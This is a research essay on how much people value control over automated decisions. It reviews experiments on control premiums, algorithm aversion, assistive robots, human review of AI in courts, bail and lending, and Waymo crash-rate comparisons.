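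Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz to measure how much people value control for its own sake. Each participant previewed logic questions assigned to her and to an anonymous partner, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. She learned only afterwards that she would have to choose, several times, between a bet that paid $20 if she got one of her questions right and a bet that paid $20 if her partner got one of his right. To maximize their expected winnings, based on their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time.

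Suppose a participant bets on herself when she thinks her chance of success is 4 percentage points lower than her partner's, but bets on him when it is 10 points lower. The midpoint, 7 points, is an estimate of the most she will give up to bet on herself. With a $20 prize, that is a control premium of $1.40. Owens and colleagues made this calculation in a 2012 working paper for the 68 or 69 people whose choices fitted such a limit. They also used a stricter measure, which counted the premium as zero for anyone who never took the worse bet.

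| Measure | Average chance given up | Value on a $20 prize | Share of average expected earnings ($8.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 5.97 points | $1.19 | 15% |
| Stricter | 3.08 points | $0.62 | 8% |

People varied widely around these averages. On the stricter measure, 45 of the 69 participants paid nothing for control, 18 paid an average of $3.02, and six paid to avoid it. Almost everyone took the better bet when the two chances differed by more than 20 percentage points. So most of these people would keep control if it cost little or nothing, and a minority would pay a noticeable amount for it, but hardly anyone would keep it whatever it cost.

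In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz had students in Zurich play a game. One player, the principal, could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or let another player, the agent, make both choices. More effort cost more but made success more likely. Each principal stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent to delegate. At that level, the principal should find keeping control and giving it up equally attractive.

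The researchers then turned each option into a plain lottery with the same odds and payouts, and asked the principals what guaranteed sum they would accept in place of each. If a principal valued the delegation lottery at 110 points and the control lottery at 100, she had needed 10 extra points to make up for losing control. On average, principals valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more than the control lottery. The gap tended to be larger when more money was at stake, which is some reason to think people don't keep control merely out of habit when little depends on the choice.

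Both experiments used human delegates, so they don't directly measure what people would pay to avoid an AI system. According to *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel found that people prefer others not to affect their payoff. If people mainly dislike interference by other people, they might object less to an AI system, unless they see it as acting for the company that made it. But Owens and colleagues think people may also prefer relying on themselves to relying on a random draw, which involves no interference by another person.

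### A small say over an algorithm

Psychologists have studied machine delegates more directly, though without putting a price on control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports an early series of experiments that paid people to forecast how well high-school students had done on a standardised test. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

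In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only 32% of participants chose to use a model when they couldn't change its forecasts, but 76% did when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, 47% chose the unchangeable model, and around 70% chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or only 2 percentiles. People who could make adjustments also forecast better, because more of them used the model.

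An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't much improve a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so a wish for better results seems a poor explanation for participants' choices. They apparently wanted some say and didn't much mind how little. This evidence is weaker than the quiz experiment's in one respect, because participants may have believed that their small corrections helped, and the researchers didn't measure that belief separately for each choice.

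In 2023 Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova repeated the comparison online and largely confirmed that people were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts, although they had some trouble reproducing the result. They also let people influence how the model was built. Choosing the type of algorithm made participants more willing to use the model, but choosing which facts it used did not. Letting people both adjust the forecasts and influence how the model was built worked no better than letting them do only one.

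People have no general aversion to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point to the millions who rely on software to choose films, partners and routes. In their experiments, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. That fits the control experiments, since using another person's estimate instead of an algorithm's gives participants no more control.

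The forecasting results are also a reason for caution about designing a right around how people feel. A company might satisfy its customers by adding a slider that barely changes the outcome. If the loan applicant could move her credit score by two points, she might feel better about the process, but the bank would still refuse her.

### Robot arms and robot forks

Laboratory experiments with small sums of money may be a poor guide to how much people value steering their own wheelchair or feeding themselves. Studies of assistive robots are more relevant, because their participants often can't do the task without a machine or a carer.

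*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which ten people with spinal cord injuries trained to use a robotic arm in weekly sessions over three weeks. One group manually controlled the gripper's position and angle. The other clicked on an object on a screen and let the arm fetch it. Both groups took about the same time. The automatic mode required much less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied.

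*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier report on the same study by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, explains that the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups and measured satisfaction with a questionnaire on competence, adaptability and self-esteem. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but with only about five people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Nobody tried both modes and chose between them. The manual users got faster and needed fewer commands over the weeks, so some of their satisfaction may have come from learning a skill.

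*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) used a feeding robot to vary control in smaller steps. The robot fed fruit to ten people with impaired movement in a laboratory, and eight more watched videos. In the least automated mode, the user chose the angle at which the fork speared the food, the angle at which it reached the mouth, and when it approached. Other modes automated one of these choices. Participants showed no significant preference between the modes, even though they agreed that making all the choices took more effort than full automation.

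Users wanted quite different things. One disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command, but also wanted to set the robot's speed. Another preferred automation but wanted the robot to ask him what to do if something went wrong. On average, participants would tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. The experiment was somewhat biased towards user control, because the robot made deliberate errors in some automated trials but always succeeded when the user chose the action.

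None of these modes was fully manual. One participant, who owned a robotic arm without automation, said that getting a single piece of fruit to his mouth took about 45 minutes. The trials took a minute and a half on average. Manual control is slow partly because a joystick controls only a few movements at once, so the user has to keep switching which ones it controls. This switching took up 17.4% of task time in an earlier study cited in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*. If such users refused all automation, they would be able to feed themselves much less.

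The fullest account comes from *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a study that tested a feeding robot outside the laboratory. Two men with quadriplegia worked on it as fellow researchers. The first, who had for a long time let only his mother feed him, thought that with a robot "it would be me feeding me." He died before the first trial at home, and a friend of his took over.

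The friend used the robot for ten meals over five days. When poor lighting confused its face detection, he didn't want it approaching his eyes by itself, so he steered it to his mouth. This took many separate movements until he found a resting position from which one button press was enough. He was happy to leave other things to the robot, and when the researchers showed him how to set up the map it used to avoid obstacles, he told them to "totally automate that." He said eating this way could take three times as long as being fed but was "weirdly empowering."

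He is one person, and a co-author of the paper, but the five other people who ate a meal with the robot also generally rated it above their carers for control and independence. So a person who wants control may have reason to prefer a machine to a human. A carer decides when the next forkful comes, and may do it badly or in a hurry. These users could pause, redirect and steer the AI system, which gave them more control than they had with a human doing the same job. They valued being able to take over at the points that mattered to them, which differed from one user to the next.

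### Preferring a human to decide

The loan applicant, by contrast, doesn't make the decision herself, whether it goes to a loan officer or a machine. If she prefers the officer, it can't simply be because she wants to decide for herself.

Many people want humans to keep control of a decision even when they see some advantage in using AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision on hiring someone and only 7% were in favour. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, while 15% thought it would be worse. So some respondents rejected a system that they considered more even-handed. They may not have thought it more accurate, though, and many respondents expected AI to overlook promising applicants who didn't quite fit the job description.

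In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment and described the human and automated versions as equally accurate. 40% signed up for the human version and about 27% for the automated one. In further experiments, people resisted medical AI largely because they thought it would overlook what was unusual about them, and they resisted it less when told that it tailored its advice to the patient. This is a concern about quality, so better systems and better evidence could remove it.

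The Pew figures and the stress experiment predate most people's experience of today's AI systems, so the size of the preference may well have changed. In 2025, Pew asked about control instead, and 55% of American adults said they wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives, as did 57% of the AI experts it surveyed. Experts know the technology far better than most people do, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain why people want more control. But the question included no tradeoff, and people readily say they want more of something when they don't have to give anything up for it.

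### From a preference to a right

The quiz experiment is consistent with Huq's phrase about an aesthetic preference, since people pay for aesthetic preferences too. It is better evidence against the stronger claim that people want control only because they misjudge their abilities. Participants did overrate themselves somewhat, but they also bet on themselves when, by their own estimates, that was the worse bet.

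The two motives call for different responses. Someone who turns off the wheelchair's assistance because they wrongly think they never hit anything is making a mistake by their own standards, and would probably want to know. Someone who knows the risk and prefers to steer is getting what they want, and Owens and colleagues doubt that such a loss should count as harm in the same way. This is a reason to tell people the odds before they refuse. In the quiz, participants who saw only the questions bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices, compared with 59.9% for those who saw their own estimates as they chose. The difference was modest and could have been chance, but a clinic could easily do something similar by showing users their own record with the assistance on and off.

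Preferences also shift with experience. The man who used the feeding robot at home began by hoping to eat while he worked, but by the end of the week he thought eating deserved his attention. A driver who insists on driving today may lose interest after a month of being driven, and a passenger who never learned to drive may not miss it. The passenger's case is a reason for caution, because people who have never been allowed much control may have learned not to ask for it. Care home residents who say they are content for software to plan their day may have a settled preference, or they may have grown used to others planning it over many years.

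A right doesn't normally depend on how strongly its holder wants to use it. Defendants get jury trials without anyone measuring what they would pay for one, and citizens who would sell their votes still have them. The 45 people who paid nothing for control therefore don't weaken the argument from domination or the idea of dignity of risk, which concern how people stand in relation to each other. The 18 who paid don't establish a right either, since people would also pay to drive faster than the speed limit, which they have no right to do.

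The spread of preferences supports leaving the choice to individuals where only their own interests are at stake. Requiring everyone to accept automation would take control away from the minority who value it highly, and banning automation would leave some people unable to eat without another person's help.

The quiz participants also paid for control out of their own expected winnings, whereas a loan applicant who asks for a human officer wants the bank, and indirectly its other customers, to pay. If she would pay up to £50 for a human decision and the officer's time costs £100, her preference is real, but the decision costs others more than it is worth to her.

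## Whether a human decision is better for the person who asks for one

The loan applicant who would pay £50 for a human decision may also hope that it will go better for her. An accurate decision-maker is best for her if she would repay the loan, but if she would default, she is more likely to get it from one who makes mistakes. Most studies measure accuracy over many cases, so they give only indirect evidence about whether a human decision would be better for her.

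Her chances also depend on how the human gets involved. A loan officer might make a fresh decision without seeing the machine's output, or might review that output and confirm or change it. The bank might instead let the machine decide the clear cases and refer only the uncertain ones to staff. She can ask for a fresh decision or a review, but under a referral system the bank's settings determine whether anyone looks at her file.

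### People, machines and both together

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) compared human review with and without AI help in Los Angeles debt cases. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. Court staff first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. In the study, 66 law students did this check, randomly assigned to work alone or with an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The assistant marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the passages it relied on. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

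| Requirement | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditor proves the last payment date and sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Creditor proves the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Creditor proves the debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Creditor proves who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Creditor asks for no more than it first claimed | 90% | 93% | 91% |

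Unaided students were less accurate than the assistant on all seven requirements. Students who used it usually did slightly better than the assistant alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Today's models are stronger than GPT-4.1, so a fresh human decision would probably compare worse now.

A debtor mainly needs the reviewer to catch a bad claim. In 18 of the reviews, the creditor was asking for too much. Unaided students caught about 11 of these and assisted students caught 17. In another 11, the court should have refused judgment altogether. Unaided students caught eight of these and assisted students caught nine.

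The court itself did much worse. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough to block them. The court had granted all six, so a human decision didn't protect these debtors. Court staff spend about four minutes on a case, and the average case file is 55 pages long.

### How review becomes a rubber stamp

Reviewers approve whatever the machine produces partly because they are short of time and partly because agreeing is often sensible. Suppose a machine is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a reviewer working alone is right in 90. A reviewer who always agrees with the machine gets five more cases right than they would alone, but their review can't help any of the five people whose cases the machine got wrong.

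The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The quotations probably helped, since a reviewer can check a quoted date against the file in seconds. In earlier experiments, explanations without such evidence sometimes made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Reviewers may also worry about blame. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation will look responsible if the defendant commits a crime. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges saw a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this happened even when the predicted risk was the same. The recommendation seems to have protected judges from blame.

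Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Telling human reviewers that an AI system is biased may not stop them from following it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some worked with an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and others with one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which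 system they had, and that relying on the second might lead them to discriminate. Participants were as likely to follow the biased system as the other one.

They also sometimes overruled the fair system to suit their own preferences, which tended to favour applicants from their own country. So a woman who asks for a human because the machine is biased may get a reviewer who repeats its bias or adds a different one. The experiment was artificial, because "good" applicants were people who had done well at adding numbers or had returned money in a game. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of oversight research relies on artificial tasks like these.

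### Outcomes nobody sees

Real decisions are hard to study for a different reason, as the evidence of a mistake is often missing. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. Looking only at the people the judge released would be misleading, because the judge chose them for seeming safe.

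When a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants. Researchers can then use what happens to the people lenient judges release to estimate what the people strict judges detain might have done if released.

Suppose a strict judge releases 80% of defendants with low risk scores, and 10% of those released miss court or get arrested again. A more lenient judge releases 90%, and 12% of those released do the same. If the trend continues, 14% would do so under a judge who released everyone in the group. This 14% is an estimate for the whole group, including the people both judges detained. Repeating the calculation for other risk scores shows what would happen if the algorithm made the decisions.

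The estimate assumes that the trend continues, so it is safest when some judges already release nearly everyone in the group. Without that assumption, researchers would know very little. In the bail study below, under the most cautious assumptions about the missing outcomes, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Judges who overrule bail scores

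*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system based on age, criminal record and current charges. Judges saw its scores and its recommendation to release or detain, and could overrule it for any reason.

A judge may overrule an algorithm because she wants to release more people, not because she is worse at predicting who is dangerous. To separate leniency from predictive skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores.

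On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overruling it at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had similar politics and experience to the rest but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing about a violent arrest in another case.

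Defendants care about going free, not just about accuracy. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the algorithm recommended releasing about 840 and detaining 160. About 100 of the 840 stayed in jail anyway, including some who couldn't pay bail, while about 86 of the 160 went free. So human discretion kept slightly more defendants in jail than it released. But a defendant the algorithm recommended detaining had a better than even chance of going free with a judge, so it would have been foolish to refuse one.

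These figures are weak evidence about the value of a hearing, because defendants had almost no chance to influence the judge's decision. Judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, normally lasted under five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests

An older study of hiring, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), reached a similar result. It examined 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the test began stayed about 25% longer, which mattered to employers because half of their workers left within about three months.

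The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour. Among 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed in the job for about 6% less time, even when managers at the same location were choosing from similar applicants.

Firms can't observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants who were passed over for yellow ones stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, though that estimate is imprecise. Greens passed over for reds stayed about 14% longer than the reds. This evidence is weaker than the bail study because the firms didn't assign managers at random and the researchers couldn't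 tell who had turned down an offer.

The red applicant who got the job benefited from the manager's discretion, even if she left after two months. The green applicant lost out, and probably never learned that the test had favoured them.

### When people catch a machine's mistake

Evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a risk score that the county introduced in 2016. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the correct scores would have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

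The Allegheny staff couldn't see the correct scores, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. The most skilled bail judges also seem to have used facts that the algorithm didn't have. This suggests that someone who knows a fact missing from the machine's data has the best reason to ask for a human decision, provided the human will hear it. The Allegheny study doesn't show that staff would improve on a tool that was working properly.

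Loan applicants can have such facts too. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how German banks handle them. One bank adviser recalled parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage. A colleague said their situation was understandable and told the adviser to process the application by hand.

### Referring only the uncertain cases

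The German banks use a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. Most of these systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning, but a bank can run an AI system in the same way.

To do so, it needs a measure of uncertainty. If the system gives an applicant a probability *p* of repaying, one common measure is entropy:

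H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%, and 1 when *p* is 50%. If a bank refers applicants to its analysts when the entropy is 0.72 or more, the analysts see everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is between about 20% and 80%.

Referral directs human time to the cases where the machine's confidence is lowest, and applicants don't have to know that they can ask for a human decision. But it depends on the machine's confidence being low when it might be wrong. For example, a system that ignores the fact that parents on leave will return to work might refuse them with high confidence because their current income is low. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, so appointing competent people is not enough.

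Referral can also burden some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that lenders often have less data on people from groups they used to turn away, which makes predictions about them less certain. Under a neutral-looking threshold for referral, more of these people wait for a manual decision. That decision depends on which officer they get, and the officer can't predict whether they will repay any better than the machine can.

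Some systems withhold an uncertain prediction from the analyst, so that the applicant gets a fresh decision. Others show it with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues think the warning is easier to defend under British equality law because it treats applicants more alike, but they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. Withholding the prediction keeps the analyst from accepting it without thought, but also deprives them of information. Which approach is better depends on how well the analyst decides alone, and the example of the Los Angeles students suggests that people may not do this very well.

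### Who asks, and who pays for it

Asking for a human can leave a person worse off. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. A third group could choose their interviewer, and nearly four in five picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The study shows that using a human at the wrong stage, in this case the interview, can hurt the applicant. It isn't evidence against human decision-makers, since humans made the hiring decisions in every group.

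An employer may also treat the choice as evidence about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on data from the same experiment. In the model, applicants gain from having the choice if employers ignore which interviewer they choose. If employers use the choice to judge ability, stronger applicants gain and weaker ones do worse than under random assignment. This is close to the unravelling that Peppet describes, and a rule against telling the decision-maker about the choice could prevent it.

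Many people never contest a decision. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond. Huq worries that those who do contest decisions tend to be better off, and he used the International Baccalaureate as an example. The Los Angeles figure doesn't show who responds, so it doesn't test this, but a process that so few people use could easily favour those with money for a lawyer or time to fill in forms.

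A successful appeal may take a place from somebody else. If a firm has ten jobs and hires a rejected applicant on appeal, it has to reject one of the ten people it first chose. The same applies to subsidised housing with a waiting list. It doesn't apply to benefits given to everyone who qualifies, or to most loans, where the cost is money.

Reviewers' time is also limited. Los Angeles staff check as many as 30,000 default requests a year, which takes about 2,000 hours at four minutes each. At ten minutes each, the limit the students had, the same work would take up to 5,000 hours. Without more staff, each ten-minute review would use the time now spent on two and a half cases. AI doesn't always save reviewers time. In the interview experiment, recruiters took about twice as long to review interviews conducted by AI as those conducted by humans.

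People may value an appeal even if it rarely changes anything. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between imaginary hiring systems. Offering an appeal to a human raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 16 percentage points. The increase was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, an appeal should have mattered more when mistakes were more common. But the researchers didn't tell participants how often appeals succeeded, so participants may have imagined very different odds.

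### A thousand loan applicants

The following figures are illustrative. Of 1,000 applicants for a small loan, 800 would repay and 200 would default. The machine wrongly refuses 10% of those who would repay (80 people) and wrongly approves 20% of those who would default (40 people). It therefore refuses 240 applicants, 80 of them wrongly.

If a loan officer decided every application without the machine, and made somewhat more mistakes than it does, she might wrongly refuse 15% of good applicants and approve 25% of bad ones. A good applicant who asked her for a fresh decision would then face a 15% risk of refusal, up from 10% with the machine.

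She would do better to let the machine decide and appeal if it refused her. Suppose a reviewer approves 75% of the wrongly refused people who appeal and 25% of the correctly refused ones. Her overall risk of refusal falls to 2.5%. But appealing also raises the chance that someone who would default gets a loan, from 20% to 40%.

Suppose that 5% of the 240 refused applicants, or 12 people, appeal. A review costs £100, a good loan earns the bank £500 and a bad one loses it £1,000. The table compares reviewing two possible groups of appellants with automatically sending the same reviewer the bank's 60 least certain refusals, 32 of which are wrong.

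| Arrangement | Reviews | Wrong refusals corrected | Extra bad loans | Net effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals, 4 of the 12 wrongly refused | 12 | 3 | 2 | −£1,700 |
| Appeals, 8 of the 12 wrongly refused | 12 | 6 | 1 | +£800 |
| Automatic referral | 60 | 24 | 7 | −£1,000 |

In the first row, people appeal at the same rate whether or not the machine was right, as Huq fears. Appeals correct three of the 80 wrong refusals, and the loss comes to £1.70 per applicant if the bank passes it on. In the second row, people who know of a mistake in their file are more likely to appeal, and the reviews save more than they cost. The value of appeals therefore depends heavily on whether people can tell that the machine was wrong about them, which is a reason to give them an explanation first.

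Richer applicants might make all the successful appeals. If the 80 wrong refusals were split equally between richer and poorer applicants, and three richer applicants won their appeals, 37 wrong refusals would remain among the richer applicants and 40 among the poorer. Abolishing appeals would remove this inequality, but only by refusing three more people who deserved a loan. It would be better to help poorer applicants appeal.

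Automatic referral corrects more mistakes than either group of appeals, and nobody has to ask for it. But it doesn't cover the other 48 wrongly refused applicants, because the machine's confidence was high in their cases. They can get a human decision only by appealing.

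## How much risk manual driving puts on other people

A person who insists on driving may injure somebody else, which is a more serious harm than the money a bank may lose when a loan applicant insists on a human officer. How often opting out leads to injuries depends on how much more dangerous human drivers are than automated cars. The evidence on this is better than for any other opt-out that endangers others, because American companies must report crashes involving automated cars and the police have recorded ordinary crashes for decades.

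Nearly all the useful data come from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Other companies also report their crashes, but they publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive without a human, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Fifty million driverless miles

The best independent study came out in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police.

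Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies and ordinary drivers report different things. Until mid-2025, companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Ordinary drivers often fail to report far more serious crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of those that injure someone go unreported.

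Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 company reports and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They removed 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or weren't crashes, and two more without usable descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known brand. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

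The data on human drivers came from police records for the same urban areas. It excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
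| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's higher rate in Austin comes from two crashes, compared with the roughly 1.9 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate. The San Francisco comparison may be unfair to Waymo because its cars mostly drove in the dense city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the overall result only from 68% to 67%.

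The reasonable-person test matters much more. The 736 incidents include 372 with driverless Waymo cars. Counting them all would give about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, but the human rate leaves out small bumps that nobody reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used an AI model to apply a similar test and classified 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 61% below the human rate.

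Waymo's cars also hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Jang found a similar pattern across all companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, whereas human drivers do both equally often. This ratio would be misleading if driverless cars caused other drivers to hit them by braking too sharply. Jang found no sign of that, but the check was indirect.

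### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Of its eleven crash types, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest improvement over the human benchmarks. The IIHS study is not fully independent of this one, because it took its Waymo mileage from this paper and used the same federal crash reports.

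In September 2026 Waymo published newer figures, for 271.3 million miles up to the end of June in five metropolitan areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | −95% |
| Anyone injured | −82% |
| An airbag went off | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | −86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | −82% |

The first row represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's cars have now driven 21 million miles in Austin with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the two early crashes were probably bad luck.

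Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison is a good check on both studies because it doesn't use this correction or depend on a judgement about what a reasonable person would report.

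In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. But empty cars can't explain the figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who are outside the car either way. Those figures are therefore the most relevant to whether manual drivers endanger other people.

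Insurance claims measure harm to others more directly. According to Waymo, a study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re covered about 25 million miles and compared claims that other people brought after crashes. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars.

### What the data can't yet show

Nobody can yet say how far automated cars reduce deaths. IIHS found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance on the same roads. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes. Waymo says even its current mileage is too small for a statistical test of deaths alone. Its 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, which are much more common.

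The published comparisons cover ordinary city streets. Waymo's cars have driven relatively little on freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. None of the cities in the data gets much snow. Someone driving on a country road in a Minnesota winter therefore can't assume that an automated car would drive more safely.

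Results from a company fleet may not carry over to privately owned cars. Remote staff can help a Waymo car when it meets something unusual, while a private owner might put off a repair or leave the sensors dirty. The automation that carmakers widely sell to the public still needs an attentive driver. IIHS warns that supervising it is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much.

Other companies' cars may also be less safe than Waymo's. In 2023, Cruise's driverless cars had 38 reportable crashes, while Waymo's had 16. Teoh and colleagues couldn't compare the two fairly because they didn't have Cruise's mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A law based on the assumption that all automated cars are as safe as Waymo's would go well beyond the evidence.

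### Calculating the added risk

The risk that someone adds by driving manually, instead of using an automated car for the same trips, is:

added risk to others = miles driven × (human harm rate − automated harm rate) × share of harm borne by others

If human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year causes 0.000144 deaths a year on average. If an automated car would prevent 80% of those deaths, driving manually adds 0.000115 deaths a year. If half the victims are other people, it adds 0.000058 deaths a year among others, or about one for every 17,000 people who drive manually for a year.

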